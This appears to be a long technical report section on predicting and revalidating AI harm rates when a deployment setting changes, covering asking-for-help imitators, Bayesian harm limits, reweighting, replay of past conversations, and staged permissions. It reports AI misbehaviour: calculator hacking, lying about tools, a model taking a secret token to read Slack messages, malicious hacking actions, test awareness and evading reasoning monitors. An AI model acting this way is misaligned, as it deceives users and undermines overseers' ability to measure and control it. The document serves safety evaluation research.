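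Suppose one model of a clerk approves a familiar request with probability 0.7 and declines it with probability 0.3, while another approves with probability 0.6 and declines with probability 0.4. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action and asks the rest of the time, so it approves with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. After a payments tool appears, the first model might approve with probability 0.9 and decline with probability 0.1, while the second might always decline. The imitator then never approves by itself, declines with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.9.

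If the plausible models include the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any limit relative to the imitator is also a limit relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues use this inequality to repair the KL penalty, and it would also repair the 1/q rule. A system that stays within the limits may sometimes have no action available, so it must be able to stop and ask.

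The number of questions depends on a setting called α. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the plausible ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models and leads to more disagreement.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability that the imitator asks shrinks over time, but their limit on it is very loose. With ten actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with 99% probability, but the imitator could ask at every step for about 24 quadrillion steps without exceeding the limit. It asked far less often in a toy example, where it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency and started with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 time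 steps, it asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But the clients and their tastes never changed, so the example does not show how often the imitator would ask in a new setting.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, their algorithm can ask less and less often while approaching the mentor's level of safety. The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others.

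These methods respond only to changes the system can observe. If somebody connects an agent to a live database that looks like the practice one, the situation seems familiar, so the models agree and the agent doesn't ask a person. Even if it did, the person might make the same mistake.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also requires too much computation for realistic problems, and its guarantee holds only if the true demonstrator is among its models. A small group of trained networks could replace the full set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

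*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical algorithm based on a similar idea. It draws a response from one of several models and tends to reject it if too few of the others would have produced it. After R rejected attempts, it gives no answer. If at least s models are safe, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, even if nobody knows which ones those are. For example, if two of three models are safe, and one model gives a response a probability of 30% while the other two each give it 0.01%, the algorithm accepts that response only about 0.1% of the time when it draws it.

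The method works only when the safe models often agree on probabilities. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would usually give no answer. It also offers no protection when all the models make the same mistake.

Restricting a system to what people might do also limits its usefulness. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another noted that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps to reach it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is somewhat better than people and not catastrophic.

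### A limit on harm before each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the harm from each action just before the system takes it. This replaces the old average harm rate with an upper limit on the probability of harm in the present situation. The method keeps a set of theories about how the world works, weighted by how well they explain the data. The limit is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts for the action, and the method blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold.

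Suppose an agent is about to use a new payments tool. A theory with weight 0.90 predicts harm with probability 0.01%, one with weight 0.09 predicts 1%, and one with weight 0.01 predicts 60%. The weighted average is about 0.7%. Bengio and colleagues choose the plausible theories by the same α rule as the imitator that asks for help. At α = 0.05, the rule excludes the third theory, so the limit is the second theory's 1%. At α = 0.005, the rule keeps the third theory, so the limit is 60% and a threshold of 5% would block the payment.

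If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds at every step and for every action. This is true even if the data are not independent, such as when an agent's choices affect what it observes. A second version, for independent data, eventually holds with certainty, but the proof doesn't establish how much data that takes.

In a simulated game used to test the method, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Each option's reward varied randomly, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward, because the method blocked almost every action. With α close to 1, the method blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The risk threshold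 also mattered, because the permitted risk builds up over the 25 steps.

This approach can account for a wider permission even when the action is unchanged, if the system has information about the permission and some plausible theory connects it to harm. In a new setting with little relevant data, many theories remain plausible, so the method is likely to block useful actions as well as dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with finding a computationally practical way to calculate the weights and search for the most cautious theory. They expect to use neural networks for these calculations, but a network can make errors in unfamiliar situations, and an agent trained to get actions approved could learn to exploit those errors.

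## Can harm in a new setting be predicted from data on the old one?

Operators who plan to change a setting often have thousands of records from the old one. Using these records to predict harm in the new setting is cheaper than running new tests, and safer than waiting to see what happens after the change. How well this works depends on which part of the setting changes.

### Reweighting old results

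The simplest method is to count each old result more heavily if its situation will be more common in the new setting, and less heavily if it will be rarer. In the notation of the three-factor formula, the weight for situation x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If n old tests presented situations x₁ to xₙ and led to harms c₁ to cₙ, the estimate for the new setting is

H(new) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ

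Each situation appeared in the tests roughly in proportion to P_old, so multiplying by the weight cancels P_old and puts P_new in its place.

Suppose testers ran a customer-service policy on 10,000 cases, 10% of which were refund requests. In the new setting, 40% of cases will be refund requests.

| Situation | Old tests | Harmful results | Share in tests | Share in new setting | Weight | Weighted harmful results |
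|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 9,000 | 9 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Refund request | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29 | 100% | 100% | | 86 |

The old harm rate was 0.29%, and the estimate for the new setting is 0.86%. The new estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 1,000 refund tests. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by dividing the number of tests by the average squared weight. That average is 2 here, so the 10,000 tests give about as much precision as 5,000 equally weighted ones.

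Reweighting can also estimate the harm of a changed policy if each recorded action is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, π_new(a|x)/π_old(a|x). For a quantilizer whose reference policy produced the records, the weight is 1/q for the actions it keeps and zero for those it drops. Suppose 20 of 10,000 recorded actions were harmful, but none of them is among the 100 best-scoring actions that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep. Multiplying the measured harm rate of 0.2% by 1/q gives an upper limit of 20% for the quantilizer. Since all 100 kept actions were harmless, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of about 3%.

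All of this assumes that an action does as much harm in the new setting as in the old one. If a live database replaces an identical-looking practice one, every weight is 1, so the estimate doesn't change.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every situation that can occur in the new setting had some chance of occurring in the tests. A new payments tool breaks this condition, because P_old is zero for every input that includes the tool's description, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. An operator may not notice, because the sum includes only recorded situations. One check is the average weight, which is 1 in the table but would be 0.7 if 30% of the situations in the new setting never occurred in the tests. An operator can calculate this average only with a good estimate of the new mix.

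Exact overlap almost never holds for language models, since long conversations rarely repeat word for word. Evaluators therefore weight groups of similar cases, such as refund requests, and assume that the harm rate within each group stays the same. That assumption can fail, as in the earlier health example.

In tasks with many steps, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose half of all tool calls fail in the tests and three-quarters fail in the new setting, whatever the agent does. A failed call then has a weight of 1.5 and a successful one has a weight of 0.5. As the number of calls grows, a few runs with many failures come to dominate the estimate.

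| Tool calls per run | Average squared weight | Equally weighted runs that 10,000 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 1,070 |
| 20 | 87 | 115 |
| 50 | 70,000 | Less than 1 |

At 50 calls, the records are nearly useless because the sequences of successes and failures typical of the new setting hardly ever occurred in the tests. Overlap still holds, since every sequence was possible in the tests.

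### A robot guarantee outside its tested range

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee for new cases if they come from the same source as the old ones. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a robot study, measured how changing the source affects one such guarantee.

The robot's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each decision, the software adds random noise to a movement to produce eight candidates and chooses the best-scoring one, much like best-of-K sampling. This doesn't help if all eight are unsafe, so Singh and colleagues trained a predictor of safety violations, which here mostly meant using far more force than a skilled demonstrator would. The robot acts only if the predicted risk is below a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out decisions, aiming for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe, and repeated the calibration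 on many random splits.

| Conditions after calibration | Calibrations in which the 5% limit held | Median share of executed actions that were unsafe | Median share of decisions on which the robot acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 86% | 2.7% | 78% |
| More randomness in the policy | 81% | 4.1% | 71% |
| Different objects | 78% | 3.8% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 79% | 4.4% | 72% |
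| Noise of 0.25, after calibration on 0.02 to 0.20 | 34% | 8.7% | 84% |

When noise was outside the tested range, the limit held in only about a third of calibrations. The robot also acted slightly more often than before, although its actions had become more dangerous. The median unsafe share rose gradually, from 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21 to 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a somewhat wider range than the operator expects to need.

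Even under unchanged conditions, the limit failed in 14% of calibrations. Some of these failures are due to chance, since the theory guarantees the limit only on average. The calibration step also limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot did nothing. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit allows up to 6.4% of its executed actions to be unsafe.

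The limit held less often for new tasks than for new objects. When Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven of ten tasks and tested it on the other three, the limit held in 74% of calibrations for handling tomato sauce, 71% for milk and 42% for ketchup. They also checked whether disagreement among the eight candidates could serve as a warning. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise but was unrelated to safety violations. It might have shown that the noise had left the tested range, but not which actions were unsafe. All the experiments took place in simulation.

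### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI reuses old situations instead of old results. Its researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had held with one model and had the next model continue them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from a recent deployment, keep each one up to a particular user message, and delete the rest.
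2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in software that resembles the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, using another model as the judge. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare.

This method changes the policy π but keeps the mix of situations P from the earlier deployment. It mainly forecasts how a new model will behave in a familiar setting, but its errors also indicate how much the setting matters.

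Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, disallowed sexual content and lying about tools, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models, so the main results provide little evidence about business agents. The sample also left out employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

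One test compared two ways of predicting whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common: the replays, and OpenAI's existing tests of disallowed content, which use hard prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Of the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%).

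Some of this gap comes from the extremism category. Every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change in all three releases, which counted as three misses. Without extremism, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

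Forecasting the actual rate was harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Earlier rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
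| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given a figure too low by a factor of about three.

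OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. But for GPT-5.4, all seven forecasts that missed by a factor of more than 1.6 were too low, which made the model look safer than it was.

Replay came closer to the truth than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Replay therefore seems most useful for categories where behaviour changes a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones those will be.

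Williams and colleagues registered one set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 launched. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the launch, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Replay came closer than the hard prompts in six of nine categories, but this result depends on those corrections, so they don't treat it as confirmatory.

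### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated software differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. This replay used the same model and conversations as the real deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. They compared it with the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

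The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the calculator-hacking error. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed.

This suggests that one month's chats predict the next month's fairly well, but the result comes from successive versions of the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a major change in what a model can do. Even within a single deployment, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this.

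Replay also covers only one reply at a time. The new model continues a conversation that an older model shaped, so its own earlier mistakes never affect its reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments with chats, but the compounding errors described earlier could matter more in agents' tasks, which are often much longer.

The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for this. If a developer replays a dangerous topic 100 times as often as it really occurs, each of those results gets a weight of 1/100. Jones and colleagues'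 method of extrapolating to more queries might also help. But neither approach can find a failure that occurs only in situations missing from the old conversations.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a record of an old task contains only the results of the old model's calls. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because the model could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

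Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using GPT-5.4's records to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it in the copy and return the real output.

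To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. However, the judge was based on the same model as the simulator, so both may have missed the same flaws. The sample also included only tasks for which the researchers had the complete code.

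OpenAI later used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had about half as many serious flags overall.

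The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time, as the judge mistook it for the real run in 42.6% of comparisons. OpenAI cautions that these figures are better evidence about use inside the company than about use by its customers, whose tasks differ.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers usually cannot get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

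The companion analysis *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. The replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though no model in the original chats had behaved that way. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's behavior if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

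Predictions were much worse in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The raw errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably explain much of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. Poor overlap between the WildChat conversations and agents' work would produce this pattern. Few of the conversations resemble a long task with tools. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

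### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and this recognition may change how it behaves. Tests often contain cues that real use does not, such as an exam-style question or an obviously invented company. These cues are in the input x, so they are part of the setting, and the policy can respond to them as it can to any other part.

Suppose a model does no harm whenever it recognises a test, and the tests it recognises are otherwise as risky as the rest. If it recognises half of the tests, its harm rate in real use is twice the measured rate, and if it recognises 99%, its harm rate in real use is 100 times the measured rate. Reweighting could help only by discarding the tests it recognises, which in the 99% case would leave 10 out of every 1,000.

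Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in conventional tests, replayed chats and real ones. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation came from a test, and used other monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was aware of being tested. One such sign is metagaming, or reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

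| Measure | Conventional tests | Replayed chats | Real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model judges that the conversation is a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests | Within a factor of 2.6 of real chats | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real chats | 0.12% |

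The figures in the top row measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it did so while working. The model's judgements relied largely on obvious cues, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. The written reasoning is better evidence of what the model considered during the task, but it leaves out anything the model noticed but didn't write down.

Replay may work less well with newer models. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A mixture of other models produced the original traffic, so Astra's higher rate could come from the model rather than from the replay. Even without the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

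Astra showed awareness of being tested far more often in conventional tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model takes risks because it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the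 simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, the exercises overstate the real danger. But Mythos 5 had published its malicious package after wrongly deciding that the real internet was a simulation, so an operator can't rely on a model to tell the difference.

The trend continued in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz considers a bad sign because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

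Better evasion is also a problem for replay. For deception and similar misbehaviour, the judge reads the model's reasoning, both in the forecast and in the check after release. If the model hides the evidence from the judge both times, the predicted and measured rates will agree, but both will be too low.

### A product with no past traffic

A company launching a new kind of product has no conversations of its own to replay. It can use conversations from a similar product or a public collection, but as the WildChat results show, the forecast will be weakest where the new use differs most from the use in those conversations.

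If the company is adding a tool to an existing product, it can replay the old conversations with the new tool available. Replaying 100,000 customer-service emails with a payments tool would show whether the model starts paying refunds that nobody has approved. This tests how adding the tool's description changes the model's handling of old requests. But no customer in those emails demands an instant payment or tries to trick the system into making one, because the old system could not pay anybody.

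The company can still calculate how much remains unknown. Suppose it expects 30% of requests to involve payments, and replay supports a limit of 0.1% on the harm rate for the other 70%. Without any evidence about payment requests, the reference policy's overall limit is 30.07%, and the 1/q rule gives no useful limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. To lower the reference policy's limit to 1%, the company needs to show that at most about 3.1% of payment requests lead to harm, which takes roughly 100 independent tests with no harm. To lower the quantilizer's limit to 1%, it needs to show that at most 0.1% of payment requests lead to harm, which takes about 3,000 such tests.

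## What would it take to validate the policy again?

When a developer can't estimate from old records how much harm a policy will do in a new setting, they have to revalidate it by running new tests there. The number of tests depends on how much of the old evidence still applies, how low the harm rate has to be, and whether the operator can limit the damage in other ways.

Suppose a company's staff ask a chat assistant about company rules and have it draft text, which they copy into their own emails. The assistant is a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Testers ran its reference policy on 30,000 independent requests and found no harmful replies, so by the rule of three the harm rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. The company now wants the assistant to read and send email and to open, edit and delete shared files, and it will accept harm in at most 1 task in 1,000. It could proceed in seven steps:

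1. Record the old setting and keep the full test records.
2. List everything that will change.
3. Decide which factor each change affects: the mix of situations (P), the policy's choices (π) or the cost of each action (C).
4. Identify the old results that still apply.
5. Run matched tasks in the old and new settings.
6. Widen the permissions in stages.
7. Compare each forecast with what happens in use.

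### Listing the changes

The record of the old setting should include the model version, the standing instructions, any tool descriptions and filters, who sent the requests, and how the testers defined harm. The company should also keep every test input, action and verdict, because an average alone can't be reweighted for the new setting. EU law depends on a similar baseline. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that the legal test for a major change compares a system with its first assessment, and that general-purpose systems usually lack one.

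| Part of the setting | Before | After | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Email and file tools | Every input includes tool descriptions that nobody has tested (P) |
| Permissions | None | The user's mailbox and the shared files | A mistake can expose or destroy data (C) |
| Horizon | One reply | Up to 30 tool calls | The assistant's own actions create new situations (P) |
| Users | Staff | Staff, and anyone who emails them | Outsiders' text enters the input (P), and some outsiders may want to do harm (C) |
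| Instructions | "Answer the question" | "Complete the task" | The input changes (P) |
| Connected systems | None | Mail server and file store | Results and errors enter the input (P), and actions take effect (C) |

No row affects π, because the company is keeping the same model. CERRE suggests a similar list for regulators, which also includes changes to safeguards (such as filters) and to human oversight.

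A change in a neighbouring system is also a reason to validate the policy again. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may then receive scores outside the range its testers used and perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

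### Which old results carry over

The chat results still apply to staff who use the assistant without tools if the software leaves the tool descriptions out of their inputs and they ask the same kinds of questions. For other uses, the company needs a specific reason to think the old evidence applies to the new setting.

Evidence that a model cannot do something can also apply to a setting where the model has fewer tools and less help. Suppose the developer spent weeks trying to get the model to break into a mail server, giving it hacking tools, expert help and extra training, and it never succeeded. An assistant that uses the same model with only email and file access probably can't do it either. But if the developer tested the model only in chat, its failure is little evidence about an assistant with tools, because tools let the model do things it couldn't do in the test.

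This argument can fail if the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, or if the model recognised the test and held back. It can also fail if the new setting supplies something the tests lacked. A password in a shared file could let the assistant into a server it could not have hacked, much as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file. And many of the assistant's likely mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, require no special ability.

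Tests under wide permissions may also cover narrower ones. If the company tests the assistant with permission to delete files and then withdraws that permission, the assistant can do no more damage than before, as long as it behaves the same way. But it may respond to a refused call by doing something worse, much as Qwen3-30B-A3B turned to over-privileged tools when ordinary ones failed.

If the tool descriptions and instructions stay the same, each task proceeds as it did in the tests until the first refused call. The company can therefore calculate a limit:

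harm rate with narrow permissions ≤ harm rate with wide permissions + r × f

Here r is the share of tasks in which the assistant makes a call that the narrower permissions refuse, and f is the chance of harm after a refusal. The company can measure r from the old logs, but f requires new tests. Suppose the harm rate with wide permissions was 0.01%, r is 5%, and f is 2%. The limit is then 0.11%, eleven times the old rate. If the software instead ends the task at the first refused call and hands it to a person, the assistant can do no further harm, so f is zero and the old limit still holds. People then have to finish 5% of the tasks.

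### Why past service is weak evidence

The company might also point to years of use without trouble. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows why relying on such a record is risky. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

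One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely below that limit while the routine ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

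The routine served no purpose after lift-off. It ran for the first 40 seconds of flight because earlier Ariane rockets needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to alter software that worked well.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. They also left the real units out of the full flight simulations, partly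 because they considered the units already qualified. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million.

In the three-factor formula, the software, π, stayed the same, but the new trajectory moved P to inputs that did not occur on Ariane 4. More Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because there was no overlap. If the company uses a second copy of its model to check the assistant's emails, both copies may make the same mistake, as Ariane 5's main and backup systems did.

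One reason Ariane's software was easier to test than a language model is that it would have failed every time on the Ariane 5 trajectory, so a single realistic test would have revealed the fault, whereas the assistant may mishandle a certain kind of request only once in 10,000 attempts.

Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment whose failure could injure people, allow engineers to rely on a component's past service if it is "proven in use". Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, the component must have a clearly restricted function, and documents must show that it worked reliably enough in the same or sufficiently similar conditions. If the conditions differ, engineers must analyse the differences and show, with tests where appropriate, that dangerous faults are still unlikely enough. The Ariane unit did not meet the similarity requirement because its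 trajectory was different. For a general-purpose language model, even the requirement of a restricted function would be hard to meet.

### Matched tasks

A matched test gives the policy the same request in both settings. Suppose testers write 5,000 risky requests that make sense with or without tools, such as "Tell the supplier why we are late, but don't mention the lawsuit." In chat, the reference policy drafts a message. With tools, it can also search for information, attach files and send the message to a practice mailbox. The testers count a result as harmful if the message reveals something it shouldn't.

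| | No harm with tools | Harm with tools |
|---|---|---|
| No harm in chat | 4,983 | 14 |
| Harm in chat | 2 | 1 |

The harm rate is 0.06% in chat and 0.30% with tools. The two settings gave different results for 16 requests, and in 14 of them the response with tools was the harmful one. If tools made no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven in that direction would be about 0.2%. Testers can read the 14 cases to find out what went wrong. To learn whether the tool descriptions alone caused the change, they could add a condition that gives the policy the tool descriptions but requires it to answer in prose, as Rodríguez and colleagues did.

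The company can't just multiply its old limit by five, because the requests were unusually risky and the increase may be larger or smaller for ordinary ones. Some new requests, such as "clear out my inbox", also have no chat version, so the company has to test them separately.

According to the Ariane report, the engineers left the real units out of the simulations partly because including them would have reduced precision. The Inquiry Board accepted their reasons as technically valid, but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better because the purpose was to test the whole system. This suggests testing the assistant with the real mail software and copied mailboxes instead of having another model imitate a mail server. Using the real software would also avoid some of the errors that OpenAI's researchers traced to simulated software.

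### Widening permissions in stages

After the matched tests, the company can start with permissions that limit the damage from any remaining mistakes:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the user's email and files, and write drafts | Mislead the user, who may notice |
| 2 | Send an email or edit a file after the user approves | Cause harm that the user overlooks |
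| 3 | Email colleagues and edit files without approval, while the file store keeps old versions | Embarrass people or spread private information within the company |
| 4 | Email outsiders and delete files permanently | Leak data or destroy it for good |

The second stage is especially informative because every request for approval is an attempted action that has not yet taken effect. If 4,000 employees each give the assistant five tasks a day, the company collects records of 300,000 tasks in 15 working days. The company can use the plain reference policy during this stage, so that the records measure that policy's harm rate and no quantilizer makes dangerous actions more likely. Someone still has to judge the records carefully, because a user who clicks "approve" may not have read the email.

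The setting changes again in the third stage because the assistant no longer gets a response from a person before each action. Lee and colleagues' agents broke more rules when users were silent than when users engaged critically, so each stage needs its own matched tests.

Before each stage, the company should write down how often it expects each kind of mistake, so that it can't adjust the forecast afterwards. Suppose it forecasts two misaddressed emails per 10,000 tasks, and the first 10,000 tasks produce nine. If the forecast were right, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,000, so the company should stop and find out why there were so many. A forecast that holds in one stage may still fail in the next, because outsiders could start sending the assistant different emails once they learn that it can reply.

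### What the tests cost

For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to do harm in at most 1 task in 1,000, its reference policy must do harm in at most 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300,000 independent tests with no harm to show this. In general, it needs 3/(q × target) clean tests:

| q | Highest acceptable harm rate for the reference policy | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
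| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 3,000,000 |

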